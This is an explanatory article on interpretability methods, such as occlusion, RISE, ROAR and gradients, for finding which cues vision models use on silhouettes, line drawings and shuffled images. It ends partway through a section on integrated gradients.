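# Testing what vision models rely on when objects are abstracted or taken apart

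## What it means to say that a model attends to part of an image

Object recognition is the task of naming what a picture shows. Vision models are computer programs that learn to do this from large collections of photographs with labels or captions, and the good ones matched people's accuracy on ordinary photographs years ago. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) put the error rate of the best system at the time at under 3% on a standard test with 1,000 categories and five guesses per picture, compared with roughly 5% for people.

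A low error rate doesn't show how a model arrived at its answers. People can recognise a cat in a photograph, a shadow or a few pen strokes, but a model that correctly names the cat in the photograph may depend on its outline, its fur or the sofa under it. Researchers try to find out which by changing the picture. They make abstracted images, which lack colour, texture, shading or detail but keep some of the object's form, and deconstructed images, which keep the object's pieces but separate, shuffle or misplace them. Then they ask which part of the picture the model attends to. "Attends to" has at least three meanings in this literature, and mixing them up causes much confusion. Telling them apart requires a rough idea of what happens inside the model.

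### How a model gets from an image to an answer

A convolutional neural network, or CNN, is a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters across its input, and a filter responds strongly wherever its own pattern turns up, for instance an edge at a certain angle. Early layers cover very small areas. Deeper layers draw on the outputs of earlier ones and so cover more and more of the picture, which in principle gives them access to relations between distant parts. The last layer produces one score $z_c$ for each category $c$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the image $x$:

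$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The probabilities always add up to 1. A network with 1,000 categories therefore divides all the probability among them, and ranks one highest, even for an image that resembles none of them, such as a few black lines on white paper.

A vision transformer starts by cutting the picture up. In the design of Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, an image of height $H$ and width $W$ becomes $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of $P$ pixels a side, so that 16-pixel patches divide an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 pieces. The model converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), adds a position embedding (further learned numbers that mark the patch's place), and puts one extra vector at the front, the classification token. Layer after layer, an operation called self-attention then updates every vector with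 a weighted mixture of all of them. The attention weight that sets how much patch $i$ draws on patch $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are learned transformations of the two vectors and $d$ is their length. For each $i$ the weights sum to 1. A layer runs several of these operations side by side, and each one is a "head". After the last layer, the state of the classification token alone feeds the category scores.

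CNNs and vision transformers treat spatial layout differently, which matters when the pieces of an object are shuffled. Every layer of a CNN has the neighbourhood of each pixel built in. In a vision transformer, any patch can draw on any other from the first layer on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the position embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout when training begins, so the model has to learn all spatial relations between patches from data.

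A vision-language model learns from images together with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced one such model, CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for texts, each of which outputs a vector. Training takes $N$ images with their $N$ captions and adjusts the encoders until the true pairs have a high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors) and the $N^2 - N$ false pairs have a low one. To classify a picture, a tester writes a sentence such as "A photo of a cat." for each category, computes the similarity of the image to each sentence, scales the results and applies softmax. The probability of "cat" thus depends on the other categories listed and on the wording. Using that sentence instead of the bare class name raised accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, by 1.3%. Keeping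 the word "photo" when testing CLIP on a line drawing therefore introduces a small mismatch between the text and the image.

Assistants that answer questions about pictures have another build. As the survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lays out, a vision encoder turns the image into patch features, a projector converts these into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes each step as a probability distribution over the next token, given the text so far and the visual tokens $v$:

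$$p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},\, v_1,\dots,v_m)$$

The user's question is part of the text to the right of the bar. Its wording can change the answer even when the image stays the same, so a confident answer of "cat" may depend partly on how the question was worded.

### Attention weights, influence and looking

The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are easy to read out and display as a heat map. The usual method overlays the last layer's weights from the classification token to each patch on the image, and many readers take the bright patches to be the reason for the answer. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that raw attention gives a partial view of how information flows and need not match a patch's importance. Each weight sets only how much one vector contributes to a mixture in one head of one layer, and the rest of the network may use that contribution heavily or not at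 all.

Parts of an image that receive high attention weights can contribute little or nothing to a model's answer. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) drew attention maps for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, and found that some irrelevant visual tokens receive high weights whatever word the model is processing, whether "knife" or "cup". These tokens have extreme values in a couple of fixed coordinates of their vectors. The same coordinates stand out in the language model's start-of-text token, which also receives high attention weights but carries no meaning. When Kang and colleagues removed the irrelevant visual tokens, the quality of the answers barely changed.

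Plain vision transformers have something similar. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced blotches in attention maps to tokens with unusually large values, mostly in dull background areas, which the network reuses for internal computation. According to the summary in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), which re-tests this account on other architectures, such tokens appear in large models, lose most of the information about their own patch and store information about the whole image. If so, a patch of blank wall that is bright in the attention map may hold information about the cat in front of it. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) also reports that moving the attention weights onto entirely different input tokens hardly changed the output.

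Influence on the output is a separate matter, and the one that matters for most purposes. The influence of a region or property is the difference between the probability of "cat" for the intact picture and the probability after that region or property is changed. An attribution map assigns such a number, or an estimate of it, to every pixel, region or stroke. The number always depends on which output is measured (evidence for "cat" may be no evidence for "tabby") and on what the tester put in place of the original pixels. A cue with this kind of influence is a model-salient cue, whether or not any person would notice it.

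Human looking, finally, is where a person's eyes rest. It is a poor guide to what the person uses, since someone can stare at a cat's eyes while taking in its outline at the edge of vision. Experimenters who compare people with models often measure people's answers instead. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), a participant sees a fixation square for 300 milliseconds, the image for 300 and a mask of visual noise for 200, then has 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories. The mask cuts short later processing in the brain, to keep the comparison fair with a network that processes the image in one pass. A cue is human-salient if altering it changes which categories participants click.

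### Necessary and sufficient evidence

"The model used the ear" can mean that it needed the ear or that the ear was enough. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, give exact definitions. Let $f(x)$ be the label that the model gives to image $x$. For a set of pixels $S$, let $x_S$ be the image with only $S$ visible and a masking value, such as black, everywhere else, and let $x_{\setminus S}$ be the image with only $S$ masked. Then

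- $S$ is sufficient if $f(x_S) = f(x)$;
- $S$ is necessary if $f(x_{\setminus S}) \neq f(x)$.

In both cases they also require that no smaller set inside $S$ qualifies, and they call a set complete if it is both sufficient and necessary. A set can easily have one property without the other. Suppose the model answers "cat" when it sees either ear on its own. Each ear is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because the other remains when one is covered. A tester who only covers one part at a time would conclude that ears do not matter.

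A set of pixels that is sufficient for a label can also stop being sufficient when more of the same photograph is added. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph of a ladybug in which a small set of pixels gives "ladybug" on ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, but adding a handful more (their paper has 10 in one place and 20 in another) changes the label to a kind of newt. The full photograph is labelled "ladybug" again. Sufficient pixels can also give the right label with very low confidence. The network labelled a picture of a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6, but the sufficient pixels reached only 0.04, which was still the highest of 1,000 scores. Kelly and Chockler therefore allow a minimum confidence as an extra condition, without which a claim of sufficiency is rather weak.

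These definitions identify a region of the image but not which feature in that region influenced the model. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, distinguish shape (contours and spatial arrangement, of the whole object or of a part), texture (repetitive patterns and fine surface detail) and colour. Covering the cat's left ear removes a pointed outline, a patch of fur and some orange at once. Converting the picture to greyscale removes colour from every region but leaves every region in place. Arrangement, or configural information, is even harder to assign to a region, because the position of the ears above the eyes is a relation between several parts of the image. If an attribution map shows a bright ear, the model may be responding to the point of the ear, its fur or its position on the head.

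### One cat in eight versions

In a photograph all these features agree. The outline is a cat's, the fur is a cat's, the parts are where a cat has them. Baker and colleagues make the point that texture and shape go together so closely in natural images that correct answers reveal little about which of them the network used. A demonstration by Geirhos and colleagues makes it concrete. ResNet-50 gave "tabby cat" 71.1% for a photograph of a cat. They then put elephant skin on the same cat, outline intact, and the top answer became "Indian elephant" with 63.9%. Nothing about the first result gave warning of the second. (Images of this type yield a score known as shape bias, the share of shape answers among those that match either the shape or the texture.)

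So testers separate the features. The table shows one cat under the common manipulations. All but two of the altered versions are abstracted images. The exceptions are the shuffled tiles, which are a deconstructed image, and the texture patch, which is a control because it keeps the surface but removes the form.

| Version of the cat | Removes | Keeps | Can leak or add by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
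| Photograph | Nothing | Outline, inner contours, fur, colour, arrangement | The setting: a sofa or a food bowl may suggest "cat" |
| Filled silhouette | Fur, natural colour, inner contours, background | The outer outline | Local contour detail such as the tip of an ear; the colour of the fill |
| Line drawing | Fur, colour, shading | Outer and some inner contours | The drawer's judgement about what matters; a likeness to other thin black things on white |
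| Two-tone image | Colour, grey levels, fine texture | Large areas of light and dark | Shadow borders that pass for object borders |
| Outline fragments | Most of the contour, all of the surface | Short stretches of contour in their places | Line ends and gaps that no cat has; the tester's choice of stretches |
| Geometric primitives | The individual contour, all of the surface | Rough size, proportion and position of parts | Straight edges and perfect curves, typical of manufactured things |
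| Shuffled tiles | Arrangement, long contours | Fur, colour, anything that fits inside a tile | False lines at the tile borders; a tile large enough to hold a whole ear |
| Texture-only patch | Outline, parts, arrangement | Fur pattern | Colour; short contours inside the pattern |

The last column matters as much as the others because several well-known results depend on it. Baker and colleagues ran 40 silhouettes through VGG-19, a standard CNN at the time. The correct label was among the top five for 20 of the silhouettes when they were black on white, but for only nine when they were red and seven when they were white on black, even though the outlines were identical. A cannon that the network had classified correctly in black produced the label "fire engine" in red. With outline drawings, "envelope" was the first or second label for 14 of 40 objects, probably because a white sheet with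 thin dark lines resembles photographs of envelopes. Simplifying contours can also mislead the network. A silhouette of a bear with most of its curves straightened produced the labels "warplane" and "stretcher", which is the risk noted in the table for geometric primitives.

Two-tone images, or Mooney images, have a different flaw: they make the edge of a shadow across the cat's flank look exactly like the edge of the cat. *MooneyMaker* (Reining, Matthies and colleagues, 2026) automates the standard method, which smooths a greyscale photograph and then turns pixels above a brightness threshold white and the rest black. People often cannot recognise what such an image shows until they have seen the original, and the amount of smoothing affects this more than how the threshold is chosen.

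Line drawings come from two sources, edge detectors and people. Geirhos and colleagues used an edge detector, a program that marks abrupt changes in brightness regardless of what they belong to. *SEVA* (Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues, 2023) collected about 90,000 sketches from people who had 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds to draw an object and had to decide what to leave out. These sketches therefore already reflect human judgment about which lines identify an object. Their advantage is that they come in graded levels of sparseness, which are needed to find an abstraction threshold, the level at which recognition falls to some stated accuracy.

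Manipulations meant to remove one visual cue can also affect others. Burgert and colleagues measured these side effects on 800 photographs. Shuffling tiles in a 6-by-6 grid cut their measure of shape to 18% of its original value and left their measure of texture unchanged, though that measure does not account for the false lines that shuffling creates. Smoothing away texture was less selective. A filter designed to preserve strong edges roughly halved the texture measure but also reduced the shape measure by a fifth.

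When a model fails on a line drawing of a cat, it may depend on the missing fur, or the drawing may be out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training photographs. No choice of manipulation removes this ambiguity, and Geirhos and colleagues name it as a confound in their own tests with silhouettes and edges. Baker and colleagues describe a related "latency problem," in which a network may encode shape well but still classify by texture whenever texture is available. Failure on one altered image is therefore much weaker evidence than results from a pair of tests that damage opposite kinds of information, because unfamiliarity alone would be expected to hurt performance on both.

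### Sorting cues by who uses them

To test whether people or a model use a cue, researchers alter it in an image, change as little else as possible, show the same image to both, and see whose answers change. Each cue then falls into one of four groups: both use it, only people use it, only the model uses it, or neither does.

Baker and colleagues ran two tests of this kind on six silhouettes, and one result falls in each of the two middle groups. In the first test, they rearranged the parts of each object but left most of the local edges as they were. People who had a second to look named 23% of the objects, down from 97% for intact silhouettes, while VGG-19 still had the right label among its top five for five of the six, so overall arrangement was a cue for people only. In the second test, they gave the outlines a fine sawtooth edge. People had no difficulty, but the network no longer gave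 any correct answers, which means it had relied on the smooth local contour and people had not. Six images is a very small sample, but the contrast is hard to explain by the strangeness of the pictures, since both sets were strange.

In the tests of Geirhos and colleagues, people and CNNs recognised greyscale objects on a white background about as well as coloured ones, which suggests that neither used colour. But as with the ears discussed earlier, the result shows only that colour was unnecessary when shape and texture were both present. Colour might still have been of some use without them, since a red fill was enough to produce the response "fire engine".

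Local shape, meaning the form of parts and short stretches of contour, is the best candidate for a cue that both people and models use. Burgert and colleagues disrupted it with the 6-by-6 shuffle, which reduced accuracy more than any other manipulation they tried, both for people and for a conventionally trained ResNet-50. People kept 76% of their original accuracy and the network kept 28%, so people and a model can share a cue but rely on it to different degrees. The difference also depends on which model is tested. ConvNeXtV2, a more recent CNN with a modern training recipe, kept 65% on the same images.

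## Covering and revealing parts of the image

A tester can find out how much a region of a picture influences a model by covering the region, running the model again and comparing the two scores. This requires access only to the model's output, so the same procedure works on a CNN, a vision transformer or an assistant that writes answers. However, the covered region must still be filled with some pixels, and the model responds to those as well.

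### A grey square and its successors

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether a CNN locates the object in a photograph or relies on the surroundings. They covered each part of the photograph in turn with a grey square and recorded the probability of the correct class. They then plotted the probabilities by position to make a map, in which low values mark the regions the classification depends on. The network classified a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball as "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but as "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball in view. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in one of the later layers responded to lettering on the car, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered the wheel. A strong response inside a network, like a high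 attention weight, can therefore be misleading about what the classification depends on.

Grey is an arbitrary choice. Other researchers tried a square of random pixels, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), but random pixels are no less arbitrary. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, replaced the single filler with an average over many plausible ones. Their method, prediction difference analysis, estimates what the model would answer if the content of a patch $x_w$ were unknown and only the rest of the image, $x_{\setminus w}$, were given:

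$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus w}) = \sum_{x_w} p(x_w \mid x_{\setminus w})\; p(c \mid x_{\setminus w}, x_w)$$

The sum runs over every possible content of the patch, weighted by how likely that content is given the rest. Nobody can compute this in full, so Zintgraf and colleagues drew ten samples per patch. In the simpler version the samples came from the same spot in other photographs. In the better one they came from a statistical model of small image patches, which filled a window of 10 by 10 pixels to suit the 14-by-14 window around it. The method then compares the probabilities with and without the patch as odds:

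$$\mathrm{WE}_w = \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1-p(c \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x_{\setminus w})}{1-p(c \mid x_{\setminus w})}$$

The "weight of evidence" is positive if the patch supported the category and negative if it counted against it. The window slides over the whole image, and each pixel receives the average weight of all the windows that contained it.

The sign shows which parts of an image count against a label, which a plain heat map does not. When GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "cockatoo", the bird's face supported the label but parts of its body counted against it, most likely because they supported the runner-up, "white wolf". The map also depends on which of the network's outputs is being explained. For a photograph of an elephant, Zintgraf and colleagues mapped the evidence for the top three labels, all kinds of elephant. The three maps looked much alike for the raw scores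 $z_c$ but differed for the probabilities after softmax, where the ears distinguished the three labels.

With this more careful filling, a pixel gets a high value only if it matters to the category and is hard to predict from its neighbours. A predictable pixel gets a low value even if the model relies on it heavily. The method was also slow, taking 20 to 70 minutes per image on the hardware of the time.

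### Evidence that comes in duplicate

Sliding a single window over an image can miss parts that a model relies on, whatever fills the window. Suppose a model gives the filled silhouette of a cat the following invented scores.

| What the tester covers | Score for "cat" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | |
| The left ear | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| The right ear | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Both ears | 0.35 | 0.45 |
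| Everything except the ears | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Covering both ears lowers the score by 0.45, nine times the sum of the drops from covering each ear alone, because covering one ear measures only what that ear adds while the other is still visible. The effects don't add up on the odds scale either, where the weights of evidence are 0.17 and 0.26 for the single ears and 2.89 for the pair.

Suppose also that "bear" scores 0.40 when both ears are hidden. The label has changed, so the pair of ears is necessary evidence, though neither ear is necessary on its own. The last row tests whether the ears are also sufficient for the label "cat" by revealing them and hiding everything else. "Cat" scores 0.15, so if "tent" scores 0.30, the ears are not sufficient. The model also needed something else, perhaps the curve of the head between them.

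Trying every combination of regions would be the thorough remedy, but even a coarse 7 by 7 grid has $2^{49}$ combinations, more than 500 trillion. Zintgraf and colleagues dismissed the idea as unfeasible for images in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), an earlier version of their work. Finding the smallest sufficient patch is a narrower problem with its own methods. To make a general map, most researchers test random combinations instead of trying them all.

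### Random masks: Bubbles and RISE

Psychologists had this idea before there were deep networks to test. *Bubbles* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2001) introduced a technique for finding out which visual information people use to categorise faces, objects and scenes. A participant sees a face through randomly placed windows with soft edges (the bubbles) and performs a task, such as judging whether the face is male or female. The windows change on every trial. After many trials, the experimenter identifies the locations that helped the participant by finding those that were visible more often on correct trials than on incorrect ones. The useful locations for the same face can shift when the task changes from judging gender to judging identity, so a Bubbles map describes a person doing a particular task.

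The technique is still in use, for instance in *The eyes are central to face detection* (Côté, Lamontagne and colleagues, 2026). Researchers disagree about what its maps reveal about a person's mental template of a face. Gosselin and Schyns had proposed a law linking the maps to the template, and Murray and Gold (2004) replied that it holds for linear observers, who in effect add up evidence from separate locations, but not in general for nonlinear ones. For example, an observer who treats either of the cat's ears as a substitute for the other isn't adding up separate contributions, so the law may not hold.

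RISE does much the same for networks. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, made each mask from a grid of 7 by 7 cells, switched every cell on or off with equal probability, enlarged the grid to the size of the image with smooth transitions, and shifted it by a random number of pixels. The smooth transitions keep sharp edges out of the masked picture. Multiplying the image by the mask $M_i$ darkens the hidden areas, and the model's score for the result, $s_i$, becomes the weight of that mask. The value of pixel $\lambda$ is then

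$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{s_1 M_1(\lambda) + s_2 M_2(\lambda) + \dots + s_N M_N(\lambda)}{N\,\bar{m}}$$

where $N$ is the number of masks and $\bar{m}$ is the average visibility of a pixel. If the smooth transitions are ignored, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, this is simply the model's mean score over the masks that leave the pixel visible.

If the masks hide each of the invented cat's ears half of the time, and nothing else, there are four equally likely pictures. The score is 0.80 with both ears visible, 0.78 with only the right, 0.77 with only the left and 0.35 with neither. RISE gives each region the mean score of the pictures in which it is visible, which is 0.785 for the left ear and 0.79 for the right. A blank corner has no effect on the score, but its value is the mean of all four pictures, 0.675. Zero therefore has no special meaning on a RISE map, and only differences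 between regions matter. The mean score is 0.22 lower when the left ear is hidden than when it is visible (0.565 against 0.785), and 0.23 lower for the right ear. These differences add up to 0.45, the full drop in score when both ears are hidden, whereas the drops from single occlusion add up to only 0.05.

Each real mask also hides about half of the head and body, and the score often drops sharply for reasons unrelated to the ears. Averaging out these effects takes thousands of masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and still reported noisy maps for some images, especially those with objects of varying sizes. The grid also limits the map's detail, because one cell covers about 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-pixel image.

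RISE works with any output that has a score. When ResNet-50 gave "cow" as a label for a photograph of sheep, the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues also applied the method to a captioning model, using the probability of the next word given the image and the words so far, and obtained separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in one sentence. The same method should work on current vision-language models, though it would take thousands of runs per word. RISE remains in use because it doesn't need access to a model's internals. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it, with 4,000 masks on an 8-by-8 grid, as a control for maps that do draw on the internals. If such a map does no better than RISE, using the internals has brought no benefit.

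### Deletion and insertion curves

Comparing maps requires a way to score them. Scoring a map against a box that a person has drawn around the object is unreliable, because a model may well have recognised a car by the road under it, and a map that correctly marks the road would then get a lower score. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that don't involve people.

The deletion test removes pixels a few at a time, from the highest ranked on the map to the lowest, and plots the model's probability for the category against the fraction removed. If the ranking is right, the curve drops early and the area under it is small. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a good ranking makes the curve rise early and leaves a large area. Deletion gradually tests which pixels are necessary, and insertion tests which are sufficient.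 On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.142 and 0.662 for a sliding square of 64 pixels a side.

The insertion and deletion tests use different fillers. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that a classifier can label an oval region revealed on a plain canvas as a "balloon", so they began insertion from a blurred image to avoid a sharp boundary. For deletion they kept a constant value, because they wanted the classifier to fail as early as possible, and a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contained. But a filler may cause early failure because it looks odd, and then the deletion curve falls early for almost any map, including a bad one.

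### How much of the drop comes from the mask

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this problem can be. They replaced 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value, choosing the pixels at random rather than with an attribution map. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the intact photographs to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50, trained on pictures damaged in the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information, and the original network failed because the pictures were out of distribution.

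Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester computes an attribution map for every image in the training and test sets, replaces the top-ranked 10%, 30% or more of the pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each attribution method and level of removal. The new network has learned to treat the filler as uninformative, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels held useful information. In a test on artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16, a ranking that put all the useless features first looked good without retraining, because accuracy fell quickly even when only useless features were removed. With retraining, accuracy held until informative features were removed too. Several widely used attribution methods did no better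 under ROAR than a random ranking of pixels.

ROAR has drawbacks besides the compute needed for training. As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the network tested at the end is not the one that produced the map, and it may have learned to use cues that the original ignored. Duplicated evidence is still a problem, since accuracy may hold until the last copy is removed. A tester with a finished model and a drawing of a cat wants to know what that model relies on, but ROAR measures how much a newly trained network could still learn from what is left.

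Retraining can even turn the mask into a cue. The positions of the missing pixels are extra information for the new network, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out the effect. Let $C$ be the category, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the picture after removal and filling, and let $I(\cdot\,;\cdot)$ stand for mutual information, which measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

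$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side is the information a retrained classifier can use. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixels, which the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third can cancel the second, but shrinks to zero when the mask is plainly visible in the picture, as with a uniform filler. Rong and colleagues give the example of a task in which the classifier has to determine whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, the tester removes it, and the position of the hole reveals the answer. The problem can be worse in object recognition, since a mask that exactly covers a cat leaves its silhouette.

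In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, current version 2026), Song, Cha and Seo found another weakness of ROAR, which is that it favours masks that come in solid blocks. On a set of bird photographs, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% after one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither mask depends on any model. They then blurred existing attribution maps, which clumps the mask together but cannot add information about the model, and the ROAR result improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. A good ROAR score may therefore reflect the form of the mask more than the network.

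### Missingness bias and ways around it

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and ran ResNet-50 on the results. As they removed more patches, the model's answers drifted towards a few categories unrelated to the original object, such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton", which are plausible answers for a picture full of black squares. The model classified a partly blacked-out photograph of a flatworm as a "jigsaw puzzle". By the time a quarter of the image was gone, most of the changed answers had little to do with the original object, even when the least important patches were removed first. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias. Filling the patches with other plain colours or random colours gave much the same results.

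The bias also affects attribution maps. LIME, a popular method, covers random sets of regions and fits a weighted sum to the model's scores, using each region's weight as its importance. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight filler colours. The regions it ranked highest overlapped between colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. When they tested the maps by blacking out the top-ranked regions, a random map changed the network's answers about as fast as LIME's map did.

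A vision transformer doesn't need anything to fill the gap left by a removed patch, because it works on a set of patch vectors and the set can be smaller than usual. The tester deletes the vectors of the unwanted patches before the first attention layer, and the others keep their position embeddings. With large parts of the image removed this way, the small transformer ViT-S kept its original answer or moved to a related category, and its own LIME map now clearly beat a random one. Patches exchange information in the first attention layer, so deleting the vector for the ear after that layer may leave traces of the ear in its neighbours. The same risk applies to vision-language models, where a tester may be tempted to remove visual tokens just before they enter the language model.

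Training ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random could also fix the problem, but that means testing a different network. ViT-S also handled black patches better than ResNet-50 did, though not as well as it handled deleted ones. Both models are small and old by current standards, with 26 million parameters in ResNet-50 and 22 million in ViT-S, so their particular errors are out of date. The underlying problem remains, because any model that wasn't trained on photographs with black squares still has to process them somehow.

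Softer fillers reduce the bias but leave evidence behind. When Jain and colleagues blurred the removed patches instead of blacking them out, ResNet-50 went wrong less often, but they could still roughly tell by eye what a completely blurred photograph showed. Painting in a replacement that fits the surroundings keeps the picture looking normal, but it raises the same difficulty. If a cat's ear is removed, the best fit for the gap is another ear. If the filler draws one, the score doesn't change and the ear appears to have no influence. Rong and colleagues use a simpler filler, a linear estimate plus noise, which makes the mask hard to make out. In their test, ROAD, this made rankings of attribution maps more consistent and removed the need for retraining, which saved up to 99% of the computation. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved the ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons,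 so the preference for solid blocks remained.

### Masks on silhouettes and drawings

All of these experiments used photographs, where a grey square is one surface among many. An abstracted image contains so little that the mask can become one of its main features, and what the mask adds depends on what fills it.

| Filler over the ear | Black silhouette on white | Black line drawing on white |
|---|---|---|
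| Black | The ear merges into a block with square corners | A solid block, much heavier than any stroke |
| Grey | A third tone and new straight edges | An empty grey box |
| White, like the background | A straight cut, which becomes the new outline of the head | Strokes that break off at a gap |
| Blur | A soft ear on a sharp-edged cat | Faint smears where the strokes ran |
| Painted in to fit | A new ear, or a rounded head | Strokes that the filler continues or joins up |
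| Deleted patches (transformers only) | No added edge, but the gap follows the patch grid | The same |

A white mask can change the shape of a silhouette, even though it seems to add nothing, because the boundary between black and white is all there is to see. Covering a cat's ear with a white square, for example, gives the model a cat with a flat-topped head to classify. The added straight edges can affect the result. In tests by Baker and colleagues, straightening the curves of a bear's silhouette was enough to produce the label "warplane". A black mask over the middle of a black cat changes nothing, so the body gets an influence of exactly zero, whereas a white square in the same place cuts a hole in it. The two fillers can therefore give contradictory maps of the same silhouette for the same model.

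Every RISE mask darkens what it hides, which is a reasonable way to remove part of a photograph but causes a problem with black silhouettes. Hiding the white background beside a cat's ear turns that area black, which erases the ear's outline. RISE may then assign high values to the empty background next to the cat. These values are correct in the sense that recognition depended on that area being white. Using a white silhouette on a black background avoids the problem but changes the picture in another way, and VGG-19 recognised fewer silhouettes in white on black than in black on white.

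Prediction difference analysis has a different bias on such images. The inside of a silhouette and the blank background are both perfectly predictable from their surroundings, so only the outline can receive weight. A map that highlights the outline is therefore no evidence that the model uses the overall shape. Zintgraf and colleagues found that even on photographs, removing single pixels marked mainly the outlines of objects.

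One advantage of abstraction is that it makes this kind of test easier to interpret. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, criticises attribution maps for showing where a model finds its evidence but not what it finds there, and reports that they helped real users little in complex cases. In a silhouette, the region of the ear contains only a stretch of outline, without fur or colour, so knowing that a model relies on that region narrows down what it could be using.

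Testers can also avoid masks with square corners. In a silhouette, they can redraw the outline of the head so that it runs smoothly over the place where the ear was. In a drawing, they can remove whole strokes instead of a rectangle full of pieces. Both methods leave a clean picture, but someone has to decide how the cat should look without ears. Whichever method testers use, it helps to compare the result with a matched control, in which they make a cut of the same length and sharpness elsewhere on the outline, such as along the back. If cutting off both ears lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.35, and an equal cut along the back lowers it to 0.50, then 0.30 of the drop comes from damaging the outline in general, and only the remaining 0.15 can be attributed to the ears in particular.

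## Gradient and attention maps on sparse images

A tester with access to a model's internals can make an attribution map without covering parts of the image. The usual tool is the gradient, which measures how fast the model's score changes as a pixel gets slightly brighter. Backpropagation, also used in training, computes the gradient for every pixel in a single backward pass, whereas RISE needs thousands of runs. For transformers, testers can also combine the attention weights of many layers. Researchers developed all these methods mainly on photographs. Drawings and silhouettes are harder because nearly every pixel is pure black or white, the lines are thin, and most of the picture is blank.

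### Plain gradients

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) plotted the size of the derivative of the category score with respect to each pixel $x_i$, $\partial z_c/\partial x_i$. Large values mark the pixels where a tiny change would move the score most.

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, which often misses how much a feature contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a small example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it is flat from $x = 1$ onwards, so the gradient at 2 is zero even though increasing $x$ caused the rise. Similarly, when a network's score for "cat" has levelled off, the features that raised it can have little or no gradient.

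Every pixel in a silhouette is either black or white, so it can change in only one direction, and half of the small changes that the gradient describes are impossible. The possible ones, such as a black ear turning very dark grey, are hardly visible. To remove the ear, a tester has to change its pixels all the way to white, and the gradient at black may not predict how the score changes along the way.

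### The baseline in integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with flat stretches by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline image $x'$, which stands for the absence of any object, and runs in a straight line to the real image $x$. For a model output $F$, the credit of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

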